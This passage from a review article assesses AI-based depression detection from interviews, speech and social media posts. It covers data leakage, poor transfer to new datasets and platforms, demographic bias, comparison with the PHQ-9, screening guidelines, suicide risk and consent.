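*ADAPTS* compares its model with human raters, which Lin's study doesn't do. A senior clinician rated the interviews on which the model and the original rater had differed most, without seeing the earlier scores. The model's scores differed from the senior clinician's by a total of 22 points, and the original raters' by 26. Vail and colleagues suggest that a model could therefore help to correct unusual human ratings. The totals show that the original raters' errors were about as large as the model's, but a difference of four points over an unstated number of interviews doesn't show that the model was better.

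## Performance on new datasets, languages and groups of people

Researchers usually test a model on people from the same dataset as its training cases. Those people answered the same questions under the same conditions, but a clinic's patients may be older, speak another language or talk to a different interviewer. Ishikawa and Duke audited results on the main interview datasets in May 2026. They retested models on E-DAIC one person at a time, examined whether its official test set ranks models reliably, tested two near-perfect models on other datasets, and compared scores for different passages by the same speaker.

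### Better ranking, worse decisions

Ishikawa and Duke compared three methods on the 275 participants in E-DAIC, holding out each participant in turn and training on the other 274. GPT-OSS 120B, without further training, read the whole conversation and gave a single probability of depression. A small neural network learned from embeddings of the participants' own words. The combined model was the same kind of network with GPT-OSS's probability as an extra input.

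| Method | AUC | Macro-F1 | Depressed people found (of 86) | False positives (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model alone | 0.825 | 0.686 | 58 | 51 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.647 | 0.621 | 43 | 48 |
| Both combined | 0.768 | 0.723 | 54 | 34 |

The combined model classified 13 more people correctly than the prompted model, yet its AUC was clearly lower. This can happen because AUC counts every pair of people, while macro-F1 counts decisions at one cutoff. In this invented example, D is a depressed person and N is someone without depression:

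| Model | People from highest to lowest score | AUC | Macro-F1 at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D D N D N D N N | 13/16 = 0.81 | 0.75 |
| B | D D D N N N N D | 12/16 = 0.75 | 0.87 |

Model B ranks one depressed person last, which puts four of the 16 pairs in the wrong order but causes only one wrong decision if B flags its top three people. Model A's mistakes are smaller and put three pairs in the wrong order, but it makes at least two wrong decisions at every cutoff. Like Model B, the combined model may have made a few large errors.

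The test method may also have lowered the AUC of the two trained models. Whenever the held-out person is depressed, the training data contain one fewer depressed person. A model that had learned only the share of depressed people would give each depressed person a score of 85/274 = 0.310 and everyone else 86/274 = 0.314, for an AUC of 0. The effect is much smaller for a model that has learned something useful, but it always puts the trained models at a disadvantage to the prompted one.

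The prompted model's macro-F1 depends on a very low cutoff. For each held-out person, Ishikawa and Duke used the cutoff that gave the best macro-F1 on the other 274, and it averaged 0.15. At that level, 58 of the 109 people flagged were depressed, so a stated probability of 0.15 or more meant about a one in two chance of depression. The stated probabilities were too low, probably because the model scored unmentioned symptoms as 0, which lowered both the total and the probability. The cutoff stayed between 0.13 and 0.17, but this isn't evidence that 0.15 would suit another clinic, because any two of the training groups shared 273 of their 274 people.

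The highest macro-F1 that Ishikawa and Duke know of for E-DAIC under this kind of test is 0.723. Papers that use only the official test set often report higher scores.

### Rankings based on 56 people

The official E-DAIC test set has 56 participants. To find out whether results on this set can be used to distinguish good models from slightly better ones, Ishikawa and Duke built 96 models from different combinations of text, audio, video and the prompted model's score. They ranked the models twice, once by cross-validation on the other 219 people and once by results on the official test set.

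The model that ranked first in cross-validation ranked 20th on the test set, and the test set's winner ranked 41st in cross-validation. No model ranked in the top three on both. The researchers then drew 56 people at random from the test set 4,000 times, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on each draw. The test set's original winner came first in 32.3% of the draws, and its rank was mostly between 1 and 19.

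The test set is still somewhat informative, because the two rankings had a correlation of 0.70 and about three-quarters of all pairs of models were in the same order in both. Many of the 96 models also shared most of their components, and models with nearly equal scores swap ranks easily. But small leads on this test set mean little, including Gemma 3 12B's lead of one person over Gemini 3.1 Pro in Lyu and colleagues' comparison.

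### The same person in training and test data

Researchers often cut long interviews into chunks. If they then divide the chunks at random into training and test data, parts of one person's interview end up in both. Suppose a participant mentions his parrot in five chunks, and four of them go into the training data with the label "depressed". If the fifth is in the test data, a model can label it correctly just by recognising the parrot. This is called leakage, and it raises the test score without making the model any better with new patients. Keeping all of a person's text in either the training data or the test data prevents it.

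Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies, at least six of which had leakage, meaning that they used data from the same participants for both training and testing. Another 16 described their methods too vaguely for the reviewers to tell. A model prompted without examples avoids this problem because nobody trains it on other parts of the test participants' interviews.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leakage using audio from DAIC-WOZ in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*. They built two training sets of 5,117 speech segments each and tested both on the same 714 segments from 38 people. One training set excluded these people, while the other included 714 segments from them.

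| Fine-tuned speech model | Accuracy, no shared speakers | Accuracy, shared speakers | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, all layers combined | 70.3% | 98.3% | 95% |
| XLS-R with acoustic measurements | 58.7% | 67.0% | 5% |

The last column gives the share of segments for which the model could also identify which of the 38 people was speaking, when the training data included them. Guessing would give 2.6%. The two models that recognised voices gained 28 and 39 percentage points when the training and test data shared speakers, while the one that didn't gained eight. Each participant gave one interview and has one label, so a model that recognises a voice can predict the label from the speaker's identity alone.

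Yeh and colleagues' results establish the danger of having the same participants in the training and test data for audio models. The effect on text models may be smaller because transcripts contain no voices, but people also return to the same topics and phrases throughout an interview, which could identify them. The results of a text study that doesn't explain how it divided its participants are therefore suspect, especially if its accuracy is above 90%.

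### Near-perfect models on other interviews

Two public models seem to detect depression very well in their own datasets. One applies logistic regression to embeddings of the Chinese interviews in CMDC, and the other combines text and audio from the Italian ANDROIDS conversations. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced both and tested them on held-out people from the same dataset, getting an F1 of about 0.95 for the Chinese model and a macro-F1 of 0.955 for the Italian one. They then applied the models unchanged to other datasets. The table shows the Chinese model's results on two other Chinese datasets: MODMA, which also contains interviews, and PDCH, the consultations with Hamilton ratings.

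| Test data | People | AUC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | 36 | 0.672 | 0.265 |
| PDCH, depressed = 8 or more | 62 | 0.564 | 0.127 |
| PDCH, depressed = 17 or more | 62 | 0.442 | 0.361 |
| PDCH, depressed = 24 or more | 62 | 0.422 | 0.446 |

All four macro-F1 values are what a program would score by giving everyone the same answer. The PDCH figures fit a model that called all 62 patients healthy, if 9 of them scored below the cutoff of 8, 35 below 17 and 50 below 24. With the lowest cutoff, for example, F1 is 0 for the depressed class and 2 × 9 / (62 + 9) = 0.254 for the healthy class, which gives an average of 0.127. Macro-F1 therefore rises from 0.127 to 0.446 only because a stricter definition of depression counts more patients as healthy.

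A new threshold would probably not make the model work on PDCH, since none of its three AUCs there is clearly different from chance. On MODMA, the model may have kept some ability to rank people, but an AUC of 0.672 from 36 participants is weak evidence. On the English interviews in E-DAIC, the same model had a macro-F1 of 0.238, which is the score it would get by labelling all 275 people depressed.

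The Italian model did no better. Its text component had an AUC of 0.288 on CMDC, worse than guessing. Ishikawa and Duke caution against reading much into this, because the model used an Italian-language encoder on Chinese interviews. The Chinese model's failure on other Chinese data is more informative, although CMDC and PDCH differ in more than their participants. CMDC participants all answered twelve fixed questions, while PDCH contains recorded consultations with patients, most of whom had at least mild depression. The drop in performance is well established, but these differences make it hard to identify the cause.

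### Scores that rise with the topic

The last part of the audit suggests that one cause may be the model's sensitivity to how much a participant talks about symptoms. Ishikawa and Duke had GPT-OSS 20B rate short stretches of each E-DAIC interview by how much the participant talked about depressive symptoms. They then gave a trained text model two selections from the same person, one with a lot of this talk and one with almost none. On average, the model's probability of depression was 0.42 higher for the selection with more symptom talk. For example, an invented participant might get 0.25 while talking about her job and 0.67 while talking about her sleep, even though her PHQ-8 total is the same.

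An audio model's scores hardly changed (−0.004 on average). Among the 132 people with suitable passages for both models, the gap between text and audio was about 0.41 and was positive in all five training runs. A model that detects very little would also give every passage the same score, so the stable audio scores aren't necessarily a strength.

A model can legitimately use talk of symptoms as evidence, but its scores then depend on how the interview was conducted. If a clinic's staff ask about sleep and mood more often than Ellie does, a model trained on E-DAIC would probably give their patients higher scores for the same severity of depression. The audit doesn't test this directly. It also reports one average for all participants, so it is unclear how much scores rise when people without depression discuss symptoms, perhaps only to deny having them.

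### From one platform to another

Even datasets from the same social media site can differ greatly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, note that three Reddit datasets cover different forums and periods and identify depressed users in different ways. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) trained models on one Reddit dataset and tested them on another. BERT, which could use any feature of the posts, often did worse on the new dataset than models that had to base their decisions on PHQ-9 symptoms. This requirement stops a model from learning, for example, which hobbies happened to be common among one dataset's depressed users.

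Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, report much larger drops between platforms. They trained encoders on 35,556 posts to recognise depression, anxiety, stress or none of these, and tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. They also trained the encoders further on 625 of the Reddit comments or 286 of the tweets. The table gives AUC averaged over the four categories.

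| Encoder | Original data | Reddit | Twitter | Reddit, retrained | Twitter, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.596 | 0.819 | 0.770 |
| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.862 | 0.805 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 | 0.685 | 0.611 | 0.846 | 0.961 |

These numbers reflect both a change of platform and a change in what the labels mean. The Reddit and Twitter datasets have labels for emotions, and Pall and Yadav converted sadness and disappointment to "depression" and anger to "stress". A model that correctly classifies "gutted we lost the final" as not showing depression is therefore marked wrong in this test.

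Pall and Yadav argue that the labels can't explain the drop, because it stayed about the same when they merged categories, for example into "normal" and "any condition". But the merged categories still came from emotion labels, and one of their own results suggests that the labels do matter. A fourth encoder had already been trained on Reddit's language, using the same collection of comments, before they trained it on the new task, and it still reached only 0.703. Retraining on a few hundred local examples clearly helped, but those examples introduced the new labels as well as the new platform. The study is good evidence that a high score doesn't carry over automatically, but we can't tell from it how much of the loss comes from the platform.

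Abdrazakh, Ismailova and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures for Classifying Depressive Content*, kept a simple split between depressive and other posts and included MentalBERT. They found far smaller drops in F1:

| Training and test data | BERT | RoBERTa | MentalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on Reddit and Twitter together | 92.4 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
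| Trained on Reddit, tested on Twitter | 86.8 | 88.1 | 89.3 |
| Trained on Twitter, tested on Reddit | 87.5 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Trained on both, tested on Facebook | 85.9 | 87.4 | 88.8 |

On these figures, MentalBERT loses four or five points on a new platform and stays slightly ahead of RoBERTa. The figures need confirmation from another team because the paper has several inconsistencies. MentalBERT's advantage over BERT on the pooled data is 0.052 in the text but 0.029 in the table. The two models are listed with different file sizes but described as having the same architecture and vocabulary. The Reddit and Twitter labels also seem to be assigned to users rather than individual posts, so an ordinary post by a depressed person would count as depressive. With such labels, F1 scores near 90% on single posts are surprising. The models in the first row were also trained on both platforms and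 those in the next two rows on only one, so a smaller training set may account for part of the drop.

### From forums to interviews

The move from public posts to patients matters more for screening. The clearest warning is still Ernala and colleagues' schizophrenia study, in which classifiers trained on Twitter labels did no better than chance on 29 patients and controls. For depression, researchers have mostly tested a milder kind of transfer by taking an encoder pretrained on forums and fine-tuning it on interviews.

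*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested MentalRoBERTa for bias on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The researchers split each interview into overlapping windows of 300 words and took a majority vote across the windows' predictions. They kept all of a participant's windows in the same cross-validation fold to prevent leakage between training and test data. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o mini one labelled interview in the prompt.

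| Model | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | Balanced accuracy, men | Balanced accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalRoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini, one example | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Pretraining on mental-health forums didn't make up for the shortage of labelled interviews in the study by Junias and colleagues, where MentalRoBERTa missed about half of the depressed participants. They didn't test plain RoBERTa, so the study can't show whether the forum text helped at all. The labels are also questionable, because Junias and colleagues count 42 depressed people among 186 while other teams count 56 or 57 among the full 189, a difference that leaving out three people can't explain.

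### Gender and age

Both models in that table did better for women, but a gender gap has not been established. There were only 19 depressed men and 23 depressed women, so a difference in sensitivity of 0.14 amounts to about three people. Junias and colleagues report highly significant differences in balanced accuracy for GPT-4o mini, but their tests compare 20 runs on largely the same participants. Such tests can rule out a lucky choice of example interview, but can't show that the gap would reappear among other men and women. In Zhu and colleagues' 555 interviews, all five models were more accurate for men, though accuracy also depends on the proportion of each group that is depressed.

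Junias and colleagues also tried to reduce the differences. One method trains MentalRoBERTa to minimise its error on whichever group it currently handles worst. Sensitivity rose to 0.73 for men and 0.82 for women, and balanced accuracy rose slightly for both. Another method adds a penalty for unequal errors between groups. It nearly equalised sensitivity across racial groups, at 0.98 to 1.00, but balanced accuracy was only about 0.57 in each group because the model also flagged most of the healthy people. Equal sensitivity alone is therefore a poor measure of fairness, since a program that flags everyone has the same sensitivity for every group. Telling GPT-4o mini to treat people equally regardless of gender or race made little difference to its balanced accuracy.

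Age has had less attention. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) used recordings from London, Barcelona and Amsterdam in which people with a history of depression described something they were looking forward to in the next week. The answers averaged only about 30 words. They trained classifiers on several models, including MentalBERT and MentaLLaMA, to separate people with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more from the rest.

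In the English and Dutch recordings, the speakers with more severe symptoms were six to eight years younger on average, so a model could detect signs of youth instead of depression. Perez-Toro and colleagues therefore balanced the groups by age and gender, which left 208 recordings for each experiment. Performance differed more, and more consistently, by age than by gender, and the direction of the gender difference varied with the model. This is reasonable evidence that age affects how older models perform on very short answers. Zhu and colleagues, who used longer interviews and prompted models, saw no consistent pattern by age.

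### Race

The strongest evidence of a gap between groups concerns race. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores from 868 Americans, half Black and half White. The two groups had similar ages and the same mix of genders. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use did not increase with depression. Of 23 topics that expressed negative emotions, five, including worthlessness and self-criticism, were associated with depression only among White participants.

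The team then trained one model on each group, using similar amounts of text, and measured how its predictions correlated with PHQ-9 totals:

| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

A correlation of 0.392 accounts for about 15% of the variation in PHQ-9 totals, and one of 0.126 for less than 2%. With 434 people in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A model trained only on Black participants did just as badly on them, which counts against the common explanation that such gaps arise because the training data contain too few Black people. Models built on BERT embeddings had the same problem, with correlations of 0.347 for White participants and 0.058 for Black participants when each model was tested on the group it was trained on.

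Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or may show in ways they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook posts are public, so people who face prejudice have good reason to keep signs of mental illness out of them and might speak differently to a friend or a therapist. He adds that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and that newer models may handle Black people's writing better.

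The first objection is persuasive, since the study can't separate what people feel from what they choose to post. The second is plausible but needs testing on the same posts. Junias and colleagues' interviews slightly support both, as GPT-4o mini had a higher balanced accuracy for African American participants (0.84) than for White ones (0.66). However, only nine of the African American participants were depressed. Only three of the Hispanic participants were, and MentalRoBERTa detected none of them before the team adjusted its training. In Zhu and colleagues' study, all five models were three to eight percentage points less accurate for non-White participants. The racial gap is thus well supported for public posts and older methods, but the evidence for current models applied to interviews is thin and conflicting.

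### Language

Accuracy also differed between English, Spanish and Dutch in Perez-Toro and colleagues' study, but each language came from a different city, with its own patients and recruitment. Some of the models, such as MentalBERT, had also been trained almost entirely on English. Comparing scores across studies is even less informative. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 ranked Moon and colleagues' American interviewees more accurately than their Korean participants, but the two groups also talked about different things.

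*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* tested the effect of language more directly, in a study of attitudes to mental illness. Given the same information about a friend in English and Chinese, the models rated the depression as more severe in English and were more likely to recommend a therapist. If the same thing happens with patients' own words, a threshold set on English interviews would miss more Chinese speakers, even if the model ranked people equally well in both languages. This is only a suspicion, because the study had no patients or questionnaire scores. Researchers could check it by translating a set of labelled interviews and comparing each person's scores in the two languages.

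## From test accuracy to use in a screening programme

The share of people flagged by a model who are depressed depends on how common depression is among those screened. Most of the test sets described so far have a much higher proportion of depressed people than the general population, so their results overstate how useful a screen would be in practice.

### How many flags would be right

Ishikawa and Duke's combined model found 54 of the 86 depressed people in E-DAIC and wrongly flagged 34 of the 189 others, a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.82. If a health service used it on 1,000 adults, 57 of them depressed, and it worked as well as it did on E-DAIC, it would find about 36 of the depressed people (0.63 × 57) and wrongly flag about 170 of the others (0.18 × 943).

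| Per 1,000 people screened | General population (57 depressed) | Clinic where 30% are depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people found | 36 | 189 |
| Depressed people missed | 21 | 111 |
| False positives | 170 | 126 |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 17% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged people who are depressed | 3% | 16% |

In the general population, about one in six people the model flags is depressed. In the clinic, three in five of the people flagged are depressed, but so are one in six of those not flagged, which means a negative result there gives little reassurance.

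The general formula for precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When prevalence, the share of people who have the condition, is low, false positives tend to outnumber true positives, and precision depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. Fisher and colleagues report a pooled precision of 0.78 and a pooled sensitivity of 0.76 for text-based detection. If 57 in 1,000 people were depressed, a screen with the same sensitivity could reach that precision only by wrongly flagging no more than 12 of the other 943, a specificity of 98.7%.

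The same correction applies to medical records. Ignashina and colleagues' best classifier had a precision of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 0.52 on a sample of adolescents, half of whom had depression, which implies a specificity of about 0.86. If 57 in 1,000 adolescents were depressed, the classifier's precision would fall to about 0.18.

A system with a high AUC can still miss many people who screen positive for depression. The system in *SIGMA* (2026), which combines three streams of data from clinical interviews, had an AUC of 0.89 on 56 test participants. At the usual cutoff of 10, its specificity was 0.90 but its sensitivity was only 0.59. When the researchers averaged the predictions from several training runs, the system missed 10 of the 21 people who had screened positive on the PHQ-8. Three of them had scored 16 to 19, well into the upper half of the scale. Choosing a new threshold on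 the 56 development participants didn't help.

### How the PHQ-9 compares

A text screen has to compete with a questionnaire that takes a few minutes. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019), in *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression*, measured how well the PHQ-9 agrees with diagnostic interviews. They collected the individual answers of 17,357 people from 58 studies instead of averaging published results, which can mislead because researchers often publish only the cutoffs that worked well. In an earlier meta-analysis of published figures, sensitivity sometimes rose as the cutoff rose, which can't happen when every cutoff is applied to the same people.

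Against semi-structured interviews, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.85 at the usual cutoff. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021) added 42 studies to the analysis in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* and found that both figures were 0.85. Sensitivity was only 0.64 against fully structured interviews and 0.74 against the MINI. Those interviews probably diagnose depression in some people with few symptoms, whom the questionnaire then appears to miss.

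Some participants already had a diagnosis or were in treatment and wouldn't need screening. Among people known to be neither diagnosed nor in treatment, the PHQ-9's specificity rose to 0.89 and its sensitivity didn't change. Text screens may perform worse after the same exclusion, because some models do better on DAIC-WOZ with the help of follow-up questions about therapy, which would rarely come up among the people a screening programme is meant to reach.

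Comparing 0.63 and 0.82 directly with the PHQ-9's figures flatters the text screen, because its reference label was itself a questionnaire score. Measured against an interview, its errors would come on top of the questionnaire's. Suppose the text tells the model nothing about a person's diagnosis beyond what it tells about the questionnaire score. With 57 depressed people in 1,000, the calculation runs as follows:

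1. The questionnaire is positive for 48 of the depressed people and 141 of the others.
2. The model flags 63% of everyone with a positive questionnaire and 18% of everyone else.
3. It therefore flags about 32 depressed people and 233 others.

| Screen, per 1,000 people with 57 depressed | Depressed people found | False positives | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text screen, taking its label as correct | 36 | 170 | 1 in 6 |
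| Text screen, allowing for errors in its label | 32 | 233 | 1 in 8 |
| PHQ-9, cutoff of 10 | 48 | 141 | 1 in 4 |
| PHQ-9, cutoff of 10, nobody already diagnosed or treated | 48 | 104 | 1 in 3 |
| PHQ-9, cutoff of 13 | 38 | 66 | More than 1 in 3 |

The last row uses Negeri and colleagues' figures for a stricter cutoff, a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.93. At that cutoff, the PHQ-9 can match this text screen's sensitivity with well under half as many false positives. The second row may be too pessimistic, because a person's words could contain signs of depression that the questionnaire misses, but only a study with diagnostic interviews could show whether they do.

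Levis and colleagues measured a higher sensitivity (0.94) and specificity (0.88) for the questionnaire in primary care, but about half of the positive results there were still false. Accuracy also varied considerably between studies.

*Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a 2026 review, is more favourable, concluding that language models perform about as well as the PHQ-9 at a cutoff of 10. Individual studies may report similar numbers, but a study that uses the PHQ-9 as its reference label can't show that a model equals the PHQ-9, because the questionnaire would score 100% on the same test.

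### What a text screen could add

The case for screening from text depends on reaching people or situations that the questionnaire doesn't, such as patients whom nobody asks about depression. The full US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) statement, *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), cites an estimate that only half of patients with major depression are identified. Ling and Chorney cite a figure of up to 63.6% undiagnosed. A program that analyses recorded consultations or messages to a clinic could flag some of these patients without adding to the doctor's work.

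If the clinic can contact the patient, though, it can also ask about depression directly. According to the USPSTF review, the two-question PHQ-2 finds 91% of people with major depression at its lower cutoff, with a specificity of 67%. A chatbot can also give a questionnaire. In one study described in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, 222 of 329 participants used a chatbot that offered the PHQ-9, and 168, about half of the original group, completed it. Some people will therefore avoid a questionnaire in any form, and it is unclear whether they would agree to have their words analysed instead.

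Text that already exists is a better reason to use a model, since analysing it takes up none of the patient's time. The model could then decide who gets the questionnaire. If the two tests make independent errors, this is what happens to the 1,000 people in the example:

- The text screen flags 206 people, 36 of them depressed, and only these 206 fill in the PHQ-9.
- The PHQ-9 is positive for 31 of the 36 depressed people and 25 of the other 170.
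- More than half of the 56 people with two positive results are depressed.

The clinic uses 794 fewer questionnaires and avoids most false positives, but it misses 26 depressed people, compared with 9 if it used the PHQ-9 alone. The PHQ-9 takes only minutes to complete, so these benefits don't justify missing 17 more people. The approach makes more sense for a health service that has millions of records and no practical way of sending everyone a form.

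Some depressed people also understate their symptoms on questionnaires, as psychiatrists in Moon and colleagues' study suspected in several cases. A model might identify these people from what they say elsewhere, but a model trained on questionnaire scores learns to reproduce the understatement, and people can be guarded in writing too.

Giving the text screen to everyone with a negative PHQ-9 would also produce many false positives. The model would find about 5 of the 9 depressed people the questionnaire misses, but it would flag 144 (18%) of the 802 healthy people with negative results, or about 29 false positives for each extra case found.

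Monitoring has more direct evidence. In a study by Hur and colleagues, summarised in the chatbot review, 467 people answered open-ended questions and filled in the PHQ-9, and the researchers followed them for three weeks. ChatGPT's ratings of how positive or negative the answers were predicted later changes in symptoms about as well as human ratings did, while counts from psychological word lists did not predict them. People may accept writing a few sentences every day more readily than repeating the same nine questions, and a program that compares people with their own past answers depends less on a correct threshold. The clinic would have to keep the same model throughout, because a new version could make a patient suddenly appear to improve or relapse.

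### Tests on real patients

Few studies have tested whether any of these uses helps patients. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of general-purpose models up to March 2026 and found 66. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 analysed existing data, and 7 were prospective, meaning that researchers collected new data or had people use the model as part of the study.

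Twenty-nine of the studies were about screening and diagnosis, but only two of these were prospective. In one, Hur and colleagues studied changes in mood. In the other, Jin and colleagues used a GPT-based program to screen people for depression through conversation. Its results agreed closely with clinicians' diagnoses and were better than the PHQ's, but Leung and colleagues describe the sample as very small. The result deserves a larger study, especially because the program could ask follow-up questions, which a model reading a finished transcript cannot do.

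Neither study tested whether screening led to better treatment or fewer depressed people. Leung and colleagues left out fine-tuned models and most social media research, so their count doesn't cover every kind of text screen. The chatbot review covers 18 studies up to May 2025 and had broader criteria for the type of system. It also calls for prospective studies and trials against standard care. Neither review describes a trial that randomly assigned patients to a text-based screen or no screening and compared their depression months later.

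Leung and colleagues also pooled the accuracy of three generations of GPT. For GPT-4, sensitivity was 0.83 and specificity 0.77, but these averages come from only four estimates and combine depression with anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk. The 95% prediction interval for sensitivity runs from 0.02 to 1.00, so a new study could plausibly find that the model detects almost none or almost all of the people with the condition being screened for. Leung and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on screening and diagnosis as low and note that most of the models were older.

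The chatbot review's summary is more optimistic than its evidence supports. It reports a sensitivity of 0.84 to 0.93 and a specificity of 0.80 to 0.96 for generative models in "depression and anxiety". Of the five studies it cites for the sensitivity range, only Shin and colleagues' diary study is about depression. Two of the others are about cognitive impairment, one is about schizophrenia and one is about post-traumatic stress after childbirth.

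A trial of whether screening reduces depression would be hard to run because so few of the people screened would recover as a result. Suppose the text screen finds 36 depressed people in every 1,000, half of them start a treatment they would otherwise not have had, and one in five of those recovers because of it. The number of depressed people per 1,000 would fall from 57 to about 53. A trial would need roughly 60,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

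Negeri and colleagues knew of only one trial that had randomly assigned people to screening or no screening and used the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8 questionnaire to identify possible depression. Its participants had recently had acute heart disease, and only 7% screened positive, which left fewer than 40 people with a positive result in each screened group. The trial showed no benefit from screening.

### The dispute over screening itself

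Experts disagree about whether to screen everyone, even with an accurate questionnaire. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives depression screening in adults a grade B, based on moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit, and USPSTF's *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026), a summary for family doctors, repeats that grade. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (update)* strongly recommends against routine screening with a questionnaire and a cutoff. The Canadian task force still wants doctors to ask patients how they are and to look out for symptoms.

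| | US Task Force | Canadian Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation for adults | Screen everyone | Do not screen routinely with a questionnaire |
| Trials of screening | 17, four of them with an unscreened control group | 3 that isolated the effect of screening |
| Main finding | Less depression after about six months | Little or no difference, or very uncertain results |
| Cost of the service | Not considered | An important reason for the recommendation |

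The two bodies reach different conclusions mainly because they include different trials. In 13 of the 17 trials in the American review, everyone was screened, but only the intervention group's doctors received the results. Most of the interventions also added some form of organised care. In eight trials with 10,244 participants, the odds of being depressed at around six months were 40% lower in the intervention group. If 20% of the control group were depressed, about 13% of the intervention group would be. Average symptom severity, however, did not clearly improve.

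These trials are good evidence for a package of screening and extra care, but they can't separate the effect of screening from that of care. They also provide little evidence about men, who made up only 7% of the participants.

To find out what screening adds by itself, the Canadian Task Force relied on three trials, which involved American heart patients, British patients with osteoarthritis and Chinese mothers two months after giving birth. One trial provided moderate-certainty evidence of little or no effect on symptoms or quality of life, and the evidence from the other two was very uncertain. This is a narrow basis for a strong recommendation about all adults, and the Task Force rates the overall certainty of the evidence as very low. It argues that screening definitely uses resources, while its benefit is uncertain. It estimates that screening 100 patients with the PHQ-9 gives 9 true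 positives, 13 false positives and 2 missed cases, and assessing the false positives takes time away from patients with known mental health problems.

The full Canadian guideline is *Recommendation on screening adults for depression using a screening tool* (Lang, Gray and LeBlanc, 2025). Canada and the United States also differ on screening during pregnancy and the year after birth. The American recommendation includes both, while *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period* (Lang, Colquhoun and colleagues, 2022) conditionally advises against using questionnaires to screen everyone at these times.

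The Canadian question is more relevant to a text screen. A model only supplies a flag, so its developers can't claim the benefits found in trials where patients also received organised care. The American statement supports this reading, because it warns that inadequate follow-up may lead to treatment failures or harm. A country that follows the Canadian advice has no obvious reason to replace the screen it rejected with a less accurate one. Cheaper screening would not change that, since most of the cost comes after the flag.

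### False alarms and missed suicide risk

If each flagged person needs a half-hour assessment, the text screen's 206 flags lead to 103 hours of assessments, or nearly three hours for each depressed person found, compared with about two for the PHQ-9. Recalibrating the threshold on local patients can reduce false positives, but usually means missing more depressed people. Errors may also affect some groups more than others.

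A false positive can harm the patient as well as waste money. The Canadian Task Force lists unnecessary referrals and overdiagnosis as possible harms, though none of the trials it reviewed measured them. A hurried doctor who treats a flag as a diagnosis may prescribe a drug that has side effects and no expected benefit for that patient. The American review of antidepressant trials found that suicide attempts were rare but more common among people taking newer antidepressants (0.7%) than among those taking a placebo (0.3%).

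Missing a suicidal patient is especially serious. Everyone who completes the PHQ-9 is asked about thoughts of death or self-harm, while a text screen depends on the person mentioning them. Many models are also trained or tested on PHQ-8 scores, which leave out that question, so their accuracy for depression does not measure how well they detect suicide risk. A low depression score should never count as evidence that a person is not at risk of suicide.

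General models have performed unevenly in direct tests on suicide risk. Leung and colleagues describe studies in which models were slow to refer simulated patients to crisis services, overestimated or underestimated risk depending on the model, or failed to distinguish consistently between intermediate levels of risk. All these tests used invented situations, and most of the models were older ones.

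Better detection might not improve outcomes on its own. The US Task Force considers the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk. It describes a trial of 18,882 adults whose answers to the PHQ-9's ninth question suggested a raised risk. Offering care management did not reduce suicide attempts, and a low-intensity online skills course was associated with 29% more attempts.

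A service that collects text therefore needs a plan for responding when someone discloses suicidal thoughts at night or in a diary that nobody reads until the following week. In a study of an app called Vickybot, which the chatbot review includes, 9% of the 34 users activated its suicide alert within a month, so even a small pilot needs someone ready to respond.

### Consent, privacy and regulation

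Someone who fills in a PHQ-9 knows that the questions are about depression, but posting about a bad week on Reddit is not agreeing to a health assessment, even if anyone can read the post. The chatbot review argues that patients should know when a program is involved in their assessment, how it will use their data and what its limits are. Scanning people's posts without asking them gives them none of this information.

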